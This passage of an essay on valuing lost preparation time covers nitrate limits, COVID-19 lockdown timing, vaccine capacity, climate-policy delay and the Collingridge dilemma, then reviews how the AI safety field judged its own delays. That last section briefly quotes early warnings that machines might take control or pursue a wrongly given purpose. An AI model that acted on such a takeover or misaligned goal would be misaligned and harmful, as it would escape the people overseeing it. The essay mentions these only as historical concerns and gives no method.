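The evidence on nitrate, a fertiliser residue that gets into drinking water, is much weaker. In 1980 the European Community set a legal maximum of 50 milligrams per litre and a stricter guide value of 25. It dropped the guide value in 1998, mainly because nobody had proved that such low levels were harmful. A study of older women in Iowa later found more bladder cancer where the water contained more nitrate, with signs of harm from about 15 to 25 milligrams. A Dutch study found no increase, possibly because Dutch public water contains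 little nitrate.

Andersen and Clubb estimate, mainly from the Iowa results, that nitrate in drinking water costs the United Kingdom 2.6 billion euros a year in health damage. This figure assumes that nitrate causes the cancers. If there is a 30 percent chance that it does, the expected loss is 780 million euros a year. The Iowa study came out after 1998, so it is evidence of what dropping the guide value cost, but not of whether the decision was reasonable at the time.

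For substances with even less evidence, Andersen and Clubb suggest starting from the harm that high doses do to workers and scaling it down in proportion to the dose. This assumes that a hundredth of the dose does a hundredth of the harm, an assumption that can greatly change the estimate. One study of mercury estimated the damage at $3,400 per kilogram if every dose is harmful, but $1,500 if doses below a threshold are safe.

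### An English lockdown one week earlier

Britain entered a COVID-19 lockdown on 23 March 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in November 2025 that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. According to the inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48 percent according to the chair's statement on the *Module 2 Report*.

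These figures match the results of *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, by Knock, Whittles and colleagues at Imperial College London (2021). Their model divided the population by age and stage of infection, with separate groups for care homes and hospital patients. For each of seven regions, they adjusted the model until it reproduced the recorded deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys, and then changed the date of the lockdown.

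In the model, about 48,600 people died in the first wave. Locking down a week earlier reduced this to 25,600, with a 95 percent range of 15,900 to 38,400, so it saved about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. Locking down a week later raised the toll to 132,800. This delay multiplied deaths by more in places where the epidemic had started later, by about 3.5 in the North East and Yorkshire compared with 2.2 in London.

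*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses a simpler model of England and finds a larger loss. Acting a week earlier would have prevented 74 percent of confirmed cases by 1 June and about 34,000 deaths. It would also have shortened the full lockdown from 69 days to 35, because there would have been fewer cases to bring down. Acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 93 percent of cases. This is consistent with compounding, since if one week leaves 26 percent of the cases, two weeks should leave 26 percent of 26 percent, or about 7 percent.

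The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* describes two similar exercises. Yang and colleagues predicted 351,874 cases by the end of April if measures came five days late and 40,991 if they came five days early. Dehning and colleagues found that moving social distancing in Germany by five days changed the number of cases at least threefold. The table lists the doubling time that would produce each result.

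| Estimate | Shift | Effect of the later date | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | 10 days | 8.6 times the cases | 3.2 days |
| Dehning, Germany | 5 days | At least 3 times the cases | 3.2 days or less |
| Simpler model, England | 7 days | 3.8 times the cases | 3.6 days |
| Knock and colleagues, 23 March instead of 16 March | 7 days | 1.9 times the deaths | 7.6 days |
| Knock and colleagues, 30 March instead of 23 March | 7 days | 2.7 times the deaths | 4.8 days |

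The doubling time of 7.6 days is probably that long because people had already changed their behaviour. The government had asked people with symptoms to isolate from 12 March and advised everyone to keep their distance from 16 March. Moving only the lockdown to 16 March would therefore have replaced a week in which the epidemic's growth was already slowing. The simpler model estimates the effect of a different change. It moves the voluntary distancing a week earlier as well as the lockdown, so it removes a week of much faster growth.

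### The case against the 23,000

Critics have attacked the Inquiry's figure. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) calls it "simply not credible" that one extra week of lockdown would have nearly halved deaths. It cites a review of many studies, which found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3 percent on average, and a study that found that countries that acted earlier did not have fewer excess deaths.

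A week added at the start of a lockdown, while cases are multiplying, prevents far more deaths than a week added at the end. Knock and colleagues estimated that keeping the lockdown for two more weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December, compared with 23,000 for starting it one week sooner.

The comparison between countries is a more serious objection, because it uses real outcomes. But a country that locked down on an early date may have done so because its outbreak was already severe. Early action would then be associated with high deaths even if it worked. An average across many lockdowns is also a poor guide to the effect of one imposed when an epidemic was growing fastest.

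The strongest reason for doubt is that Knock and colleagues' model allows the trend in transmission to change only on the dates of policy changes. If frightened people began staying at home two days before an order, the model would tend to attribute part of the fall in transmission to the order. Transmission did drop sharply around the lockdown, and Knock and colleagues found that only national lockdowns consistently made the epidemic shrink. But the data cannot show how much of the drop would have happened without the order.

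The estimated loss also depends on the end date. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry did not claim an earlier lockdown would have lowered the death toll for the whole pandemic, which reached 227,000 in the United Kingdom by 2023. Fewer infections in the spring would have left fewer people immune in the autumn. During England's second lockdown, each infected person infected 0.88 others on average, so the epidemic shrank. Knock and colleagues estimate that without immunity from the first wave, the figure would have been 1.05 and the epidemic would have kept growing. An earlier first lockdown might therefore have required earlier or stricter measures in the autumn.

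Even so, many of the postponed deaths would never have happened. During the first wave, the share of infected people who died fell from 1 percent to 0.79 percent, probably because doctors learned to treat the disease better and hospitals became less crowded. Vaccines received approval in December 2020. Some people who died in April would have survived if they had caught the virus in October, and others would have avoided it until they could get vaccinated.

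### What waiting saved

The 23,000 deaths are only the harm side of the loss formula. W, the gain from waiting, would have to include a week of normal work and schooling, but in this case W may be small or even negative. *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic* models an epidemic and an economy together and finds that starting measures two weeks late raises deaths by 50 percent and lowers unemployment by 2 percent. If people are very afraid of infection, the delay raises deaths by 46 percent, and it also raises unemployment by 12 percent because customers stop spending and businesses lay off staff.

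Introducing the advisory restrictions of 16 March sooner might also have shortened the mandatory lockdown or made it unnecessary, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. If the lockdown was avoidable, waiting spared people a few days of mild restrictions but led to months of severe ones.

### Vaccine factories built sooner

A lockdown responds to a virus that is already spreading, whereas building vaccine factories is preparation that governments can do while trials are still under way.

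In a hypothetical country of 60 million people, factories can make enough vaccine for 5 million people a month. Reaching everyone takes a year, and the average person waits six months. If the factories open two months after regulators approve the vaccine, everyone waits two months longer, which adds 120 million person-months without protection. If one unprotected person in 20,000 dies each month, the delay causes 6,000 more deaths.

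Building more capacity can be worth more than opening the same capacity sooner. Doubling production to enough vaccine for 10 million people a month cuts the average wait from six months to three and saves 9,000 lives. Adding capacity for another 5 million people a month cuts the wait by one more month and saves 3,000 more lives. The real benefits would be larger if the oldest people got vaccinated first and if vaccination also slowed the spread of the disease.

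Governments have to pay for early factories before they know whether the vaccine works. If opening the factories two months sooner would save 6,000 lives with a working vaccine, but the vaccine has only a 20 percent chance of success, the early opening saves an expected 1,200 lives.

### People who act before the order, or ignore it

Analysts will overstate what an earlier official order would have achieved if they credit it with all the benefit of an earlier start. In Spain, contacts and infections began to fall before the national lockdown. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility* estimates that without this earlier response, 45,400 people would have died in the first wave instead of 27,800. Analysts who assumed nothing changed until the lockdown would credit it with some of the 17,600 lives saved by the earlier response.

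Estimates for a later start have the same problem. To estimate how many people would have died if England had locked down later, Knock and colleagues had to model a hypothetical week in which deaths rose every day and the government still did not order a lockdown. Many people would probably have stayed at home anyway, so their estimate of 132,800 deaths may be too high.

People may also be less likely to obey an earlier order, because the danger is not yet visible. If cases double every three days, locking down seven days sooner should cut them to a fifth. But if people ignore the lockdown for the first four days, it has the effect of one that started only three days sooner, and cuts cases to half.

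*Estimating time-dependent contact* simulated earlier dates for the three lockdowns in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland. Most of the changes would have clearly reduced hospital admissions, but starting the second lockdown a week sooner had no clear effect in either place. People were already reducing their contacts before that lockdown began, and they had more contacts during it than during the first or third.

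Some earlier measures might have achieved little even if everyone had complied. Care homes accounted for about 28 percent of England's COVID-19 deaths by August 2020, yet Knock and colleagues found that halving contact between residents and the general population would not have made a marked difference. Staff have to be close to residents, so once the virus was inside a home, it spread regardless of how many visitors came.

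### One death blamed on several delays

When analysts study each delay separately, they can count the same death more than once, as with lung cancer among asbestos workers who smoked. Gee and Greenberg report that asbestos alone multiplies the risk by about 5, smoking alone by about 10, and both together by more than 50.

Of 50 such cancers, 10 would still have occurred without asbestos and 5 without smoking. A historian of asbestos can therefore say that acting in time would have prevented 40, and a historian of tobacco can say 45. Both are right, but their figures add up to 85, which is more than the 50 cancers that occurred.

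The total loss has to be estimated by comparison with a history in which people act on both dangers in time. One of the 50 cancers would have happened anyway, so the joint loss is 49. One fair way to divide this loss is to remove the causes in each possible order and average the number of cancers prevented by removing each one. Removing asbestos first prevents 40 cancers, and then removing smoking prevents another 9. In the other order, removing smoking prevents 45 and removing asbestos prevents 4. On average, asbestos accounts for 22 cancers and smoking for 27, for a total of 49. Economists call this average the Shapley value.

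Estimates for the pandemic can also overlap. If an earlier lockdown would have saved 23,000 people in England, and earlier advisory measures would have made that lockdown unnecessary, many of the same people would have survived in either case, so adding the lives saved in each case would count those people twice.

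## What waiting and debate were worth

An estimate of lost time should subtract W, what people gained by waiting. For a technology that has not arrived yet, most of W is usually money saved, because people who wait never pay for the preparation if they learn that the danger is not real.

Two papers from 1974 began the economic study of this gain. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered someone who wants to build on wild land that nobody could afterwards restore. If she waits a few years, she may learn how much people value the land, and she can still choose whether to build. Building today therefore has to make enough profit on average to make up for losing that choice. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the same idea. The gain from keeping the choice open is the option value of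 waiting. The OECD calls it quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

*Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants* (Rhoden, 2026) models 850 power plants whose owners decide every five years whether to close them for good. The carbon price moves at random between three levels. Making it more variable, without changing its average, raises the price at which owners close their plants by about a tenth. An owner who would close at a steady 50 euros a tonne would wait until about 55 if the price were uncertain, because it might fall again and a closed plant cannot reopen. Rhoden chose the odds of each price movement instead of estimating them from data, so the increase of a tenth is only illustrative.

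### Sunk money and lasting harm

In Arrow and Fisher's case, the irreversible step was building, so option value was a reason to preserve the land. If the irreversible step is releasing a new technology, option value is a reason to hold back the technology, but it gives little reason to postpone preparing for it.

Deciding when to prepare usually means weighing two irreversible losses. One, which favors waiting, is money sunk in preparing for a danger that turns out not to exist. The OECD mentions equipment such as fishing boats, which owners can't readily convert to other uses. The other, which favors starting, is harm that nobody can undo, such as a cancer from asbestos or carbon dioxide that stays in the atmosphere for centuries. An analyst who mentions only one of these losses has already chosen between waiting and starting.

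### A choice between two dates

Suppose preparation costs $10 million. If the danger is real, preparation saves $100 million if people begin now and $70 million if they begin in a year. If it isn't, preparation saves nothing. In a year, everyone will know whether the danger is real.

If p is the chance that the danger is real, acting now is worth 100p − 10, because people lose the 10 whether or not the danger is real. Waiting is worth p × (70 − 10), or 60p, because they lose the 10 only if it is real.

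| Chance of danger | Acting now | Waiting a year | Value of knowing the truth today | Expected harm from a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 25% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 20 | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| 60% | 50 | 36 | 4 | 18 |

The fourth column is the value of information, which is the expected gain from knowing whether the danger is real before deciding. At a 30 percent chance, someone who knew today would prepare only if the danger was real, which is worth 0.3 × 90, or 27. Without that knowledge, the best choice is to act now, which is worth 20, so the knowledge is worth 7. But waiting a year for it means a 30 percent chance of losing 30, an expected loss of 9, so acting now is better by 9 − 7 = 2. At a 10 percent chance, the knowledge is worth 9 and the expected loss from waiting is only 3, so waiting is better.

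Preparing now and waiting are equally good when p is 25 percent. The test p × B > C, which compares preparing with never preparing, gives a lower threshold of 10 percent. Between 10 and 25 percent, preparing passes that test, but waiting is still better. The justified-action date is therefore later when an answer is expected, and an analyst who ignores this will count some sensible waiting as lost time.

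The general threshold for acting now is

p = C / (C + D)

where C is the cost of preparing and D is what a year's delay forfeits if the danger is real. Here it is 10 / (10 + 30). The formula assumes that preparing would still be worthwhile after the delay.

The threshold does not depend on the total saving of 100. It would still be 25 percent if preparation saved 1,000 now and 970 in a year. An enormous danger is a reason to prepare at some point, but it is a reason to prepare today only to the extent that delay would make the harm worse.

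The threshold depends on the size of each irreversible loss. If people could recover half of the preparation money after learning the danger was not real, a needless start would cost only 5, and the threshold would fall to 5 / 35, or 14 percent. It would also fall to 14 percent if a year's delay lost 60 instead of 30.

### When debate is worth its time

Debate is worthwhile only if it can change the decision and the answer is worth more than the time spent reaching it.

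The first condition rules out many debates. Suppose people think the chance of danger is 80 percent, and a year of argument could move them only as far as 60 or 90 percent. They would prepare in either case, so waiting a year brings an expected loss of 24 and gives them only a more accurate estimate. Waiting to settle when transformative AI will arrive is worthwhile only if some answer would change what people do now.

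The second condition sets a time limit on waiting. If delay forfeits the 30 evenly over the year, each month reduces the expected benefit by 0.75 when the chance of danger is 30 percent. The answer is worth 7, so it justifies a wait of up to about nine months. It would make sense to wait for an inquiry that reports in six months, but not if the same inquiry would take two years.

Most inquiries also give a less certain answer than the one in the example. If the year's inquiry gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, waiting is worth 13 instead of 18 at a 30 percent chance of danger, and the threshold for acting now falls from 25 to 16 percent. So although weak evidence is often a reason to be cautious about spending, expecting more of it is a poor reason to wait.

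Time alone may not produce an answer. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that in Arrow and Fisher's case the information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds. Some knowledge about a new technology does arrive this way as the technology develops, but some comes only if somebody pays for it. British officials waited thirty years after the 1898 asbestos report without commissioning a count of the deaths, so W contains very little knowledge for that period.

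The value of waiting also depends on people acting once they have the answer. If the chance that they would act were only two in three, waiting at 30 percent in the example would be worth 12 instead of 18. People who say they are waiting for proof should therefore be able to say what they would accept as proof and what they would do once they had it.

An analyst can use these conditions to estimate W for a debate that is over. She lists what people learned during the debate, then removes anything that would not have changed what they did and anything they would have learned anyway if preparation had started at once, since people can prepare and argue at the same time. The remaining items show how much wasted or misdirected work the debate prevented. The estimate has to use the probabilities as they stood when the debate began, because hindsight would make waiting look worthless whenever the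 danger proved real.

### The case for cutting emissions later

Climate policy is a good test of these rules because economists have used models to argue about its timing for thirty years. By the mid-1990s the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, had published illustrative paths for stabilising carbon dioxide at various concentrations. Wigley et al. (1996), in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, objected that nobody had checked whether these paths were a realistic way for the world economy to move away from fossil fuels. They designed paths that reached the same concentrations with higher emissions at first and lower emissions later.

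On the IPCC's path to a limit of 550 parts per million, emissions peaked around 2060 at less than 9 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Without any climate policy, emissions were on course to exceed 10 billion tonnes by 2020. To stay on the IPCC's path, owners would have had to scrap power plants and factories that still worked. If they cut emissions later, they could use these until they wore out and then replace them with cleaner equipment, which might have become cheaper by then.

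Grübler and Messner (1998), in *Technological change and the timing of mitigation measures*, tested this argument with a detailed model of the energy system. When they held the costs of energy technologies constant and discounted future costs at 7 percent a year, they got almost the same emissions up to 2030 as Wigley et al. Lower discount rates brought some of the cuts forward because they give later costs more weight. At 7 percent, $100 of spending in thirty years counts as $13 today, and at 3 percent it counts as $41.

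A more realistic treatment of technology, in which equipment gets cheaper as people build and use more of it, had the same effect. Even then, emissions left the old path only gradually, because energy equipment lasts so long. Grübler and Messner therefore confirmed the calculation but rejected the conclusion that the world could carry on as usual for a few decades. Clean technologies would be cheap later only if somebody had paid to develop them first. They wanted research and demonstration projects to start immediately, and the deep cuts to follow.

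The calculation also assumes that the limit of 550 is certain. If scientists later found that 450 was the safe limit, a world that had delayed its cuts might be unable to reach it, because it could not take back what it had already emitted. The IPCC notes that uncertainty about the target tends to favour moving away from current trends faster.

### What a decade of delay costs

*The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014), by the Obama administration's Council of Economic Advisers, drew on 16 studies containing 106 pairs of model runs. Both runs in a pair reached the same climate target, but in one of them some or all countries started later. In the 58 pairs that the council could use for its main estimate, each decade of delay raised the cost of reaching the target by about 40 percent.

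Other analyses of the same runs gave estimates from 24 percent, for the least ambitious targets, to 56 percent, after adjusting for differences between the models. Estimates from single studies varied much more. In one, delaying the start of work on a target of 450 parts per million from 2010 to 2020 raised the cost by 50 to 700 percent, depending on the model, and waiting until 2030 made the target impossible to meet.

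The 40 percent figure is probably too low in one respect, because the main estimate leaves out every pair of runs in which delay more than quintupled the cost or made the target impossible. But many of the models compute the cheapest path to the target, and later start dates are already among the options, so requiring a delay can never lower the cost. For these models, only the size of the added cost is a finding. The target also stays the same in both runs, so people can't relax or tighten it in response to what they learn during the delay, which in effect sets the option value of waiting to zero.

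If governments start late and then make no extra effort, they miss the target. The council estimated that warming of 3°C instead of 2°C would cost an additional 0.9 percent of world output every year, and that warming of 4°C would cost another 1.2 percent on top of that.

Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, do allow for learning. They treat emissions as a financial analyst would treat a risky investment. The people in their model choose how much to cut emissions at a series of dates from 2015 to 2300, and at each date they learn more about how badly warming will hurt them. To find the cost of delay, Daniel and colleagues banned all cuts in the first period, then calculated how much extra consumption people would need in that period to be as well off as if they had started cutting at once.

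| Length of delay | Loss in each year of the delay | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 11% of consumption | $24 trillion |
| 10 years | 23% of consumption | $100 trillion |
| 15 years | 36% of consumption | Not stated |

A one-year delay costs about $1 trillion. The total grows roughly with the square of the delay, because a longer delay raises both the yearly loss and the number of years people bear it.

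These losses are far above those in the studies the council reviewed. In one group of models, the median cost of a 20-year delay was $4.7 trillion for a target of 550 parts per million. Daniel and colleagues find a loss about twenty times as large for a delay half as long. Much of the gap comes from what each figure includes. The $4.7 trillion is only the additional cost of cutting emissions, because the climate ends up about the same with or without the delay. The $100 trillion also includes the damage from a hotter climate and the value people place on avoiding a disaster.

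That value depends on how much warming is assumed to cause disaster. Daniel and colleagues use 6°C as a guide to the point beyond which damage becomes catastrophic and permanent, a choice they call "unduly conservative" at best and "arbitrary" at worst. Changing that threshold greatly changes the cost of early emissions in their model. They also find that the price of carbon should start high and then fall. Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen dispute this in *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices*. They argue that climate damage grows with the economy, so the price should rise with it, and that learning about the damage only slows the rise. Both sides want a price on carbon now, but they disagree about how much to do early.

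Newer work mostly supports an early start, though for a different reason. *Dynamic determinants of optimal global climate policy* (Grubb, Salas and colleagues, 2023) finds that the usual advice to begin gently and tighten later holds only if the energy system's inertia and its capacity to innovate under pressure are both insignificant. *Decarbonization Investment Strategies in an Uncertain Climate* (Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte, 2025) comes closest to the two-date example. Its planner learns only later how much carbon the world can safely emit, and can then relax or tighten the policy. Uncertainty still leads the planner to invest more at the beginning, because changing the economy in a hurry is expensive when skilled workers are scarce, which in the example means that D is large compared with C.

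*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) also supports faster cuts. It compares policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best one would have. But it leaves out learning, so it cannot show whether waiting to learn more would have been better still. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action is best if they learn slowly and might soon pass a point of no return. It reports that the second case is the usual one with realistic numbers.

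In 1979 an American scientific panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC's likely range in 2013 was the same. Scientists learned a great deal about the climate in those 34 years, but a government that had decided to wait until they narrowed this range would still have been waiting in 2013.

Waiting may even weaken the will to act. *AlphaGalileo's Delayed Climate Mitigation Could Trigger a Socioeconomic Tipping Point* describes a 2025 model by Rong Wang of Fudan University that casts doubt on the idea that worsening damage will eventually force countries to cut emissions. According to *Delayed climate action may leave us with no solution*, once damage takes a tenth of income in the model, the calculated benefit of avoiding another tonne of emissions falls and society cuts less. A single model is thin evidence for that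 threshold, but the direction of the effect is plausible because poorer societies have less to spend on the future.

Much of the dispute disappears once it is clear what would be postponed. In the studies behind the 40 percent, the path without delay typically begins with a low carbon price that rises over time, so it also leaves the most expensive cuts for later. Wigley et al. had a good case for postponing those cuts. The case for postponing research, demonstration projects and a first carbon price is much weaker, because these cost little and no likely discovery about the climate would have made them useless.

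### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for knowledge has another drawback when the technology becomes harder to change in the meantime. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The evidence dilemma that governments face over AI is a version of this problem.

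Leaded petrol fits the description well, because refineries and car engines had come to depend on lead by the time researchers could measure the harm to children. CFCs fit only in part, since spray cans were still easy to change when the warning came.

Early action is not always the better response to the dilemma. Suppose that changing a technology costs 10 now and 60 once it has become established, and that the change saves 100 at either date if the danger is real. If p is the probability that the danger is real, acting now is worth 100p − 10 and waiting until the truth is known is worth 40p, so acting now is better only when p is above about 17 percent. At 10 percent, it is better to wait, even though the change will cost 60 if the danger turns out to be real.

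Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be mistaken, and watching for signs of a mistake. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. In the example, his approach means spending a little now to stop the later cost from rising to 60. A city that is unsure about a new transport system can try it on one route before rebuilding its streets, and a government can license a product for five years instead of permanently.

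### Starting with cheap, slow steps

The two-date example allows only full preparation or none, but most preparation can be done in part. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that some conclusions about option value change when people can choose something in between.

Suppose the same preparation has two stages. The first costs 2 and covers slow work such as surveys, training and drafting laws. The second costs 8 and covers quick purchases. People could complete the first stage now, wait a year to learn whether the danger is real, and pay for the second only if it is. If the danger is real, this saves 90, which is 10 less than doing everything at once. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the staged plan is worth 82p − 2.

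| Chance of danger | Everything now | Wait a year | In stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 6 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 20 | 18 | 22.6 |
| 50% | 40 | 30 | 39 |

The staged plan is the best of the three for any chance between about 9 and 44 percent. Two people who put the chance at 10 and 40 percent would disagree about whether to prepare fully now, but they should agree on the first stage and can settle the rest while that work goes on.

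The formula C / (C + D) gives each step its own threshold. If a survey costs 1 and delaying it would lose 20, it is worth starting at a 5 percent chance of danger. If an equipment order costs 50 and delaying it would lose 10, it should wait until the chance is above 83 percent. Cheap, slow steps therefore come first, and expensive, quick ones come last. Cheap, quick steps can wait without much harm. The hard cases are steps that are both expensive and slow, like building a vaccine factory, and a careful debate about the evidence is most likely to be worth the time for these.

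The swine flu programme of 1976 could have followed this order by making the vaccine first, which was the slow step, and injecting people only if cases appeared outside Fort Dix. The government would still have paid for the doses, but it would probably have avoided most of the side effects and lawsuits. If the virus had returned, people would have gone some weeks without protection, which could have done great harm if the virus had spread as fast as the 1918 strain.

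A staged plan can fail to reach its second stage if a government keeps paying for studies to avoid an expensive decision. One safeguard is to write down at the start what evidence will trigger the next step and when officials will review it. Announcing these terms also helps companies, because owners like those in Rhoden's model have a reason to put off their own decisions for as long as the policy debate continues.

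Stopping the first stage halfway can waste the work already done. Grübler and Messner describe the Lockheed TriStar, an airliner whose production fell from 41 aircraft in 1974 to six in 1977. Lockheed laid off many of the workers and lost their experience. When production recovered, the planes of the early 1980s cost more, after inflation, than those of the early 1970s. If a research team loses its funding after the first scare, its successors may likewise have to relearn the work when the danger returns, with less time to do it.

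## How AI safety and AI policy have judged their own lost time

People who work on AI risk have argued for years about whether they wasted their lead time. Nearly everything they have written about it is opinion, much of it from people who were involved at the time, and the few measurements concern forecasts and laws, not harm.

### Warnings from 1951 to 1965

The earliest warnings about AI are almost as old as the computer. The mathematician Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, argued that once machines could think they would soon outstrip people, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Science* that people who gave a fast machine the wrong purpose might be too slow to stop it. This problem is close to what researchers now call misalignment.

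In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, so quoting only his line about control makes the paper look like more of a warning than it was.

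None of the three had evidence beyond reasoning about machines that did not exist, and it is hard to name anyone who could have acted on their warnings. Counting from Turing's talk gives 75 years of lost time, but safety research in the 1950s would have been about machines that had almost nothing in common with today's. At most, the warnings could have justified paying a few people to keep working on the question.

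### The dismissals of 2015 and 2016

The warnings found a wide audience after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and prominent people began to answer them. The Register reported in March 2015 that Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng was arguing that the problem might be real one day, but that nobody needed to work on it yet.

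Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, supported a similar view with a survey in MIT Technology Review in September 2016. He had asked fellows of a leading AI society when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5 percent expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5 percent later than that, and 25 percent never. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected in the same magazine that he had asked when it would come, not whether it would be dangerous. They were right. A distant date also does not show that preparation can wait, since some preparations take decades.

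The dismissal with the most direct bearing on policy came from the White House. In October 2016, its National Science and Technology Council concluded in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy. It argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the concerns were justified. That argument is good only if those things include slow steps, such as recruiting officials who can test advanced AI systems. The American government announced an institute for that purpose in November 2023, seven years later.

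### Unprepared for public attention

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, newspapers and governments took up AI risk within months. In mid-2023 a longtime reader of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, posted the question *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* The reader saw twenty years of technical research but no media training, policy contacts or plain explanations for the public, and asked why work on these had not begun ten or fifteen years earlier.

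The most detailed answer came from a commenter who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and said there were too few people. Around 2019, staff there discussed the hostility between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, which seemed likely to get worse once the subject became popular. They had practical ideas for reducing it, such as attending each other's conferences, but nobody had time. The institute had dozens of topics that each needed a whole organisation but got about a fifth of one junior person's working week. Toby Ord was writing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, and the commenter still thought this was a better use of his time, because people at the United Nations later read it.

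This reply implies a small u in the loss formula. It also means the loss came partly from earlier choices, because the field was small in 2019 partly due to too little recruiting. Ord had argued in 2014 that an hour spent on recruitment could yield a hundred hours of work later. If he was right, the shortage of people does not excuse the whole delay, because part of the loss dates from the years when more people could have been recruiting.

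Other commenters blamed a mistaken forecast. In the early 2000s many people expected a lone programmer with the right insight to build AI in a basement, after which it would rapidly improve itself. In that scenario there would be no public debate to prepare for. One commenter had mostly ignored the technology behind ChatGPT until OpenAI released an earlier language model, GPT-3, in 2020. Another thought it was not clear until ChatGPT that AI would matter to the public and to governments well before it reached human level. If there was reason to prepare a public campaign only from GPT-3 onward, the field lost about two and a half years before ChatGPT rather than fifteen.

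Some of the inaction was deliberate. According to one reply, people at the forum and at two related organisations resisted mass persuasion, partly because they feared its effect on their own thinking. A 2022 contest for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk was controversial on the forum for being too political. Any assessment of the harm from this delay would also have to count whatever clear thinking the resistance protected, which nobody has tried to estimate.

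One commenter rejected the premise, arguing that AI risk had become a respectable concern among leading researchers, that polls showed a receptive public, and that the British government was spending millions on safety. Another, who had worked in Washington for about a year and a half, knew 10 to 20 people in AI policy fairly well and had met perhaps 100 more, most of whom had started before 2022. This is the closest thing to a count in the exchange, but it covers only one person's acquaintances. The original poster eventually admitted to having had an inaccurate picture of the field. An estimate of lost time based on one forum will miss the work of people who never posted there.

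At least one researcher, connected with the Center for AI Safety, foresaw the attention and cut back technical work in 2022 to prepare for it, because language models were nearing a test score that might alarm Google and well-connected people at a party had begun to worry. But people who had prepared for some other future had less reason to say so in that discussion. Another commenter said the question showed "massive hindsight bias", since the field could have wrongly prepared for many other futures.

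The most specific proposal was that a donor should have spent up to $1 million, several years earlier, on five to ten accessible books about AI and other major risks. Ord has since estimated that a book takes about five years from planning to real influence, so work on them would have had to start by 2018, two years before GPT-3.

### A plan for an early arrival

Marius Hobbhahn repeated the complaint in a narrower form in January 2025. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), he thought it plausible that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company by 2027, and was concerned that nobody had published a detailed plan for that case, although some people had published checklists and lists of ideas. He works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, so he was well placed to hear of such a plan if one existed.

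His complaint is easier to check than most in this debate, because a single adequate plan would refute it. Companies may have had private plans, but outsiders cannot criticise those and other companies cannot copy them.

A reply to *What's the short timeline plan?* pointed out that Hobbhahn's suggestions assumed governments would not react in time. The commenter found this assumption plausible but objected that the suggestions left out work that would make the US government more likely to act, or to act well. A planner who leaves out governments because they are slow will not ask them to start early, which makes a late response more likely.

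### Whether arguing about dates displaces work

In April 2025 Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued that people in the field spend far too much time forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. In her view they had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close, so they should already have moved on to solutions. She thinks a strategy is too fragile if every new forecast changes it. She had also seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse, because they treated the median forecast as a deadline.

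Comparing projects only at the median arrival date can favor the wrong one. Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 3, 5 or 12 years. A slow project produces nothing for three years and then 10 units of benefit a year until arrival, while a fast one produces 5 units a year from the start. At the median of five years, the fast project has produced 25 units and the slow one 20. Averaged over all three dates, the slow project produces more, about 37 units compared with 33.

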